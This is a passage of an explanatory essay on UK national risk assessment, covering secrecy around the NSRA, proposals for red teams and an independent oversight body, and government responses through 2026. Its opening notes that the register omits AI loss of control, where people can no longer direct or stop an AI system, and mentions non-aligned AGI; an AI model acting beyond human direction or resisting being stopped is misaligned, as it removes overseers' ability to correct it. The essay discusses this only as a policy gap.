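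It works less well for an emergency that AI itself might cause, such as loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a February 2026 question about whether the next register would include such scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment, replying that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's separate AI risk register covered loss of control. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not discuss loss of control, and none of the new risks described in the July 2026 guide concerns it.

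The government used to place this danger in the distant future. In its first National AI Strategy, it spoke of taking seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities whose aims conflict with those of people. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Lord Rees co-founded, welcomed this passage. In the 2023 debate, a member of the Lords committee likewise listed artificial general intelligence alongside climate change as a "generational" risk, according to Parallel Parliament.

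Officials have tried two ways of dealing with uncertainty about AI. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* stopped at 2025 partly because the technology was moving so fast, which was Hargreaves's reasoning applied to AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) looked further ahead by describing five possible futures, replacing a set the office had developed in 2023. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), they range from slower progress than expected to a take-off that brings rapid growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". The scenarios are not government policy, but 2030 falls within the five years over which the government now assesses floods and power cuts.

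## Did secrecy keep out the challenge the assessment needed?

Outsiders might have caught some of these faults earlier, but few could see the assessment. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee blamed a "culture of secrecy". It argued that classification limits who can check the NSRA, leaving in place mistakes that a wider group might have found.

The committee had good evidence that too few people could check the assessment. The government employed or appointed many of the reviewers. The Cabinet Office told the committee about nine expert groups (an annex on method released since then lists ten), but details such as their membership were not readily available. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether a group had the right expertise, or how close its members were to the department whose work they were reviewing.

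Secrecy obstructed even some of the reviewers the government relied on to find mistakes. Ian Lisk chaired the Natural Hazards Partnership, a consortium of public bodies that checks parts of the NSRA. He said some of its agencies lacked the security clearance to read the more classified material, which made a full review "from end to end" difficult.

Hargreaves largely conceded the point, telling the committee that finding a way to bring in independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". His admission is more credible because he ran the process and otherwise praised it highly.

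Other witnesses thought outsiders came in too late. Simon Harwood of Cranfield University said it felt as though debate happened within government "and then we are told after decisions have been made". Tim Watson, a cyber security professor at Warwick, said policy groups often bring in a single expert when they need one. He suggested lasting teams of officials, academics and business people instead. This is sensible because an expert who arrives after a department has chosen its scenario can correct a figure but will find it much harder to argue for a different one.

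The committee also said that local resilience forums, councils, volunteer groups and businesses struggled to get the information they needed, though the forums did receive hard copies of the Official-Sensitive NSRA. This problem is partly separate from whether the assessment was challenged enough, because it mostly affects how well people can use it. But local responders could also spot some mistakes, such as a plan that assumes more emergency shelter than their area has.

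### Would more readers have found the mistakes?

It is harder to show that the mistakes survived because of secrecy. If each reader independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing an error, ten readers would all miss it about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and fifty readers about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). But if the error rests on an assumption that every reader shares, fifty readers may be no more likely to notice it than ten.

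If more people had read the 2019 NSRA, they would probably have caught at least one error, the stray per cent sign in the threshold for hazards. Anyone who checked the arithmetic could have found it, although it may not have done any harm.

But classification cannot be the main reason why the best-known error, the one about COVID-19, lasted. The government had published the 100-death scenario in the 2017 register, more than two years before the pandemic, so any outside expert could have objected to it. The "absolute consensus" about influenza that Hargreaves described is a better explanation.

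The committee could fairly answer that the public register gave the figure of 100 deaths without the department's full working, so an epidemiologist who thought it far too low could not check every assumption behind it. The committee's concern also went beyond classification to officials' fear of criticism, which it thought could make them rely on secrecy unnecessarily. Officials who fear criticism may also ignore it even when they publish their figures.

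Publication and red teams therefore solve different problems. Publication brings in more readers, who are good at finding small mistakes and outdated facts. A red team's job is to attack the assessment, so its members have a reason to question an assumption that everyone else accepts. A red team in 2019 might have asked what would happen if the next pandemic were not influenza.

### Which risks need secrecy?

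One witness told the committee that there were "very good reasons for a degree of secrecy around malicious risks", but that secrecy about other risks prevented outsiders from challenging the assumptions behind the likelihood and impact scores. The committee names the witness in its text as David Blagden, an international security lecturer at Exeter University, but cites Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, in the footnote.

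The distinction is a good starting point, because a terrorist, unlike a storm, can learn from a published scenario. But it does not fully separate dangerous information from information that is safe to publish. An entry about flooding could help a saboteur if it named an electricity substation that a whole city depends on, while an estimate that a major cyber attack would cost more than £1 billion would hardly help an attacker. It would make more sense to protect details of particular weaknesses and intelligence sources, whatever the type of risk.

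Keeping all malicious risks secret would also keep outsiders from examining the scores that are least certain. The government could instead clear more outside experts to read the classified parts. That would also have helped Lisk's agencies. Publishing the Official-Sensitive version might not have helped them, since he was complaining about "some of the more classified information".

The committee went further and said that much of the information in the Official-Sensitive NSRA should be public. The government did not let committee members read that version until June 2021, the month their hearings ended. Members also spoke privately with two successive ministers about possible changes to the NSRA. Because they kept the NSRA's contents out of their report, they could not give an example of a passage that was needlessly secret.

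The government withheld very little from the 2023 register, which supports the Lords' criticism of its secrecy. Officials may have rewritten some entries to make them safe to publish, but they could presumably have done the same in 2021.

### What the committee asked for

In its press release, carried by WiredGov, the committee called for a "presumption of publication", under which the government would publish the content of the Official-Sensitive NSRA unless doing so posed a direct risk to national security. Officials would have to justify keeping something secret. The committee thought they had chosen secrecy too readily.

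A witness had also called for a red team to challenge the NSRA. The committee's report is again inconsistent about who it was, naming the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter in the text and Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, in the footnote. The committee itself recommended red-teaming in emergency exercises, which is a narrower proposal because an exercise usually tests whether people can carry out a plan and may leave the scenario behind it unchallenged.

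The committee's main proposal for independent challenge was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a new Government Chief Risk Officer. Under the full recommendation, reprinted in the Cabinet Office's reply, the office would analyse and audit the country's preparedness, set standards and commission research. A standing council of experts would provide "independent challenge, oversight and strategic direction". The committee also wanted the government to base a target for resilience spending on the office's findings, which would have given the office some influence over budgets.

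The office would keep a digital library of lessons from past exercises and emergencies. The committee proposed opening it to officials, local responders, the devolved administrations and parliamentarians. It did not mention the public, which is a little odd given how much the report criticised secrecy.

Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman also pointed out that any one major risk is unlikely to happen during a government's term, so no government has much incentive to prepare for it. An independent office with permanent staff could keep pressing for preparations after a change of government.

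Civil servants may also find it hard to challenge risks that ministers create. Lord O'Donnell told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that government did not sufficiently evaluate the possible consequences of major constitutional changes and other political decisions. The committee agreed that the assessment should cover them. Hargreaves was pleased that the process was free of political interference, but an assessment without interference can still avoid subjects that would embarrass ministers.

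It was difficult to decide how independent the new body should be. Sir Oliver Letwin, the former Cabinet Office minister, wanted it to have statutory powers. Brian Collins of the National Preparedness Commission wanted it at arm's length, but "not totally", and said "the length of the arm is critical". A body too close to government might come to share its assumptions, but one too far away might not see the classified evidence, and ministers could ignore it more easily.

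### A decision deferred

In its March 2022 reply, the Cabinet Office agreed that risk planning needed stronger accountability and checks. It said its own review had found it could improve how it involved other people and shared the results of the NSRA. But it postponed a decision on the office and the Chief Risk Officer until after the Covid-19 Inquiry and a review of crisis capabilities led by the Home Office's most senior official.

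It worried that a new body might end up "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". This is a reasonable concern about the power to set standards, because a department that met an outside body's standards could blame them if its plans failed. It is a much less convincing objection to independent challenge, because company directors, for example, remain responsible for their company's accounts even though an auditor checks them.

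The Cabinet Office also pointed to existing work. It had set up the UK Resilience Forum in 2021 to discuss resilience with local government, businesses and voluntary groups, and the CCS had commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. Several hundred people from inside and outside government contributed to the wider review of the NSRA. This consultation mostly concerned the method, and a better method does not guarantee that anyone will question a department's next pandemic scenario.

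Ministers regained a formal role in checking the assessment, although they are hardly independent of the departments they run. A subcommittee of the National Security Council had signed off the 2019 NSRA, but the government disbanded the subcommittee that July. The Lords asked for a replacement before the next NSRA, and the government had created one by the time it replied.

In January 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a minister told the Lords that the government had accepted "nearly all" the committee's recommendations "in whole or in part". That description was generous, because the government had agreed only to consider the main institution proposed. A witness quoted by UK Parliament later noted that the appointment of a chief risk officer "has not happened". The witness suggested that someone outside the responsible department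 should oversee its work on a risk, and that independent experts accountable to Parliament should scrutinise both the department and that overseer.

### What can the public read now?

The government has made much more progress on publication. The later registers list individual scenarios and their scores, whereas the 2020 edition often gave only a group average. The 2026 edition is 223 pages long and has a separate guide.

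Many of the published risks are malicious. The UK Government's guide lists terrorist attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, deliberate disruption of space systems and a conventional attack on the UK mainland. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reports the addition of interference in the democratic process. Officials evidently think they can publish much about malicious risks without helping an attacker, which weakens the case for keeping the whole category secret.

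Fuller entries have also made it easier for outsiders to criticise the register. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted it to include how well existing countermeasures work, how capable the country is of responding, which department or team is responsible for each risk, and deadlines for further action. Some of this could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. But naming the responsible department would reveal very little, and without deadlines Parliament cannot easily tell whether a department is late.

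### Red teams and the independent body

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry revived the proposals for outside challenge in its *Module 1* report of July 2024. It found that "groupthink" had often undermined advice to ministers, and recommended that the UK government and the devolved administrations bring in red teams from outside government and the civil service to challenge the evidence, policies and advice on major emergencies. The recommendation went further than the Lords committee's proposal for exercises and was a better answer to the consensus about influenza.

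The inquiry also proposed an independent statutory body that would advise governments on their planning, assess how well prepared the country was and recommend improvements. Unlike the Lords committee, it wanted a temporary version set up within a year, before Parliament passed the necessary law.

The government answered the inquiry in January 2025 and published its Resilience Action Plan that July, but it did not set up the independent body. It also kept the lead government department system, which the inquiry had wanted to abolish for emergencies affecting the whole of society. Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan* records a Lords debate in which one speaker objected that this system spread responsibility too widely and could leave nobody in charge during a crisis. The Cabinet Office would keep what the speaker called a "central but supporting role".

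Westminster Brief records that a peer was still asking in July 2026 for an independent body to mark "the Government's homework". The peer wanted it modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which advises on and monitors the UK's climate policy.

In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended the current system of lead departments and warned against concentrating everything in one place. A week later the security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, and Hargreaves explained to the committee why the government preferred to keep work on risks inside departments. Their case is strong for writing plans, because the health department knows more about hospitals than a central office would. But an independent body could check those plans without taking over the work.

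The Lords set up the National Resilience Committee in January 2026 to examine how prepared the country was, and it published *Are we ready?* on 16 November. According to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the committee found that the government had not communicated national risks "openly or consistently enough". A 223-page register had come out four months earlier, but the committee was mainly concerned with what ordinary people know. It said the public lacked a full picture of hostile activity by Russia, China and Iran, and told the government to stop being "squeamish" about threats. It also wanted every household to receive a booklet on how to prepare, which would reach many people who will never open the register.

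The committee said less about how to challenge the NSRA. Its report of about 100 pages gave risk assessment no more than three, judging by the contents list published by the House of Lords. According to a summary of the report by the consultancy SAMI, the committee wanted both the NSRA and the register to assess and test scenarios in which risks interact. The committee's own summary and key recommendations include neither a red team for the NSRA nor an independent body to check it.

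Councils made a complaint similar to the one they had made to the earlier committee's inquiry. Ford (2026) reported in *Lords inquiry finds councils left out of emergency planning* that the peers found central government was holding back local preparations. The Hazards Forum (2026), a forum for specialists, told the committee that knowledge about hazards was still too divided between fields.

The new committee mainly proposed stronger leadership inside government, with a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest grade of the civil service. The Chief Risk Officer proposed in 2021 had a similar title but would have led a body outside any department. A senior civil servant may have more influence over departments than an outsider, but would find it harder to contradict ministers in public.
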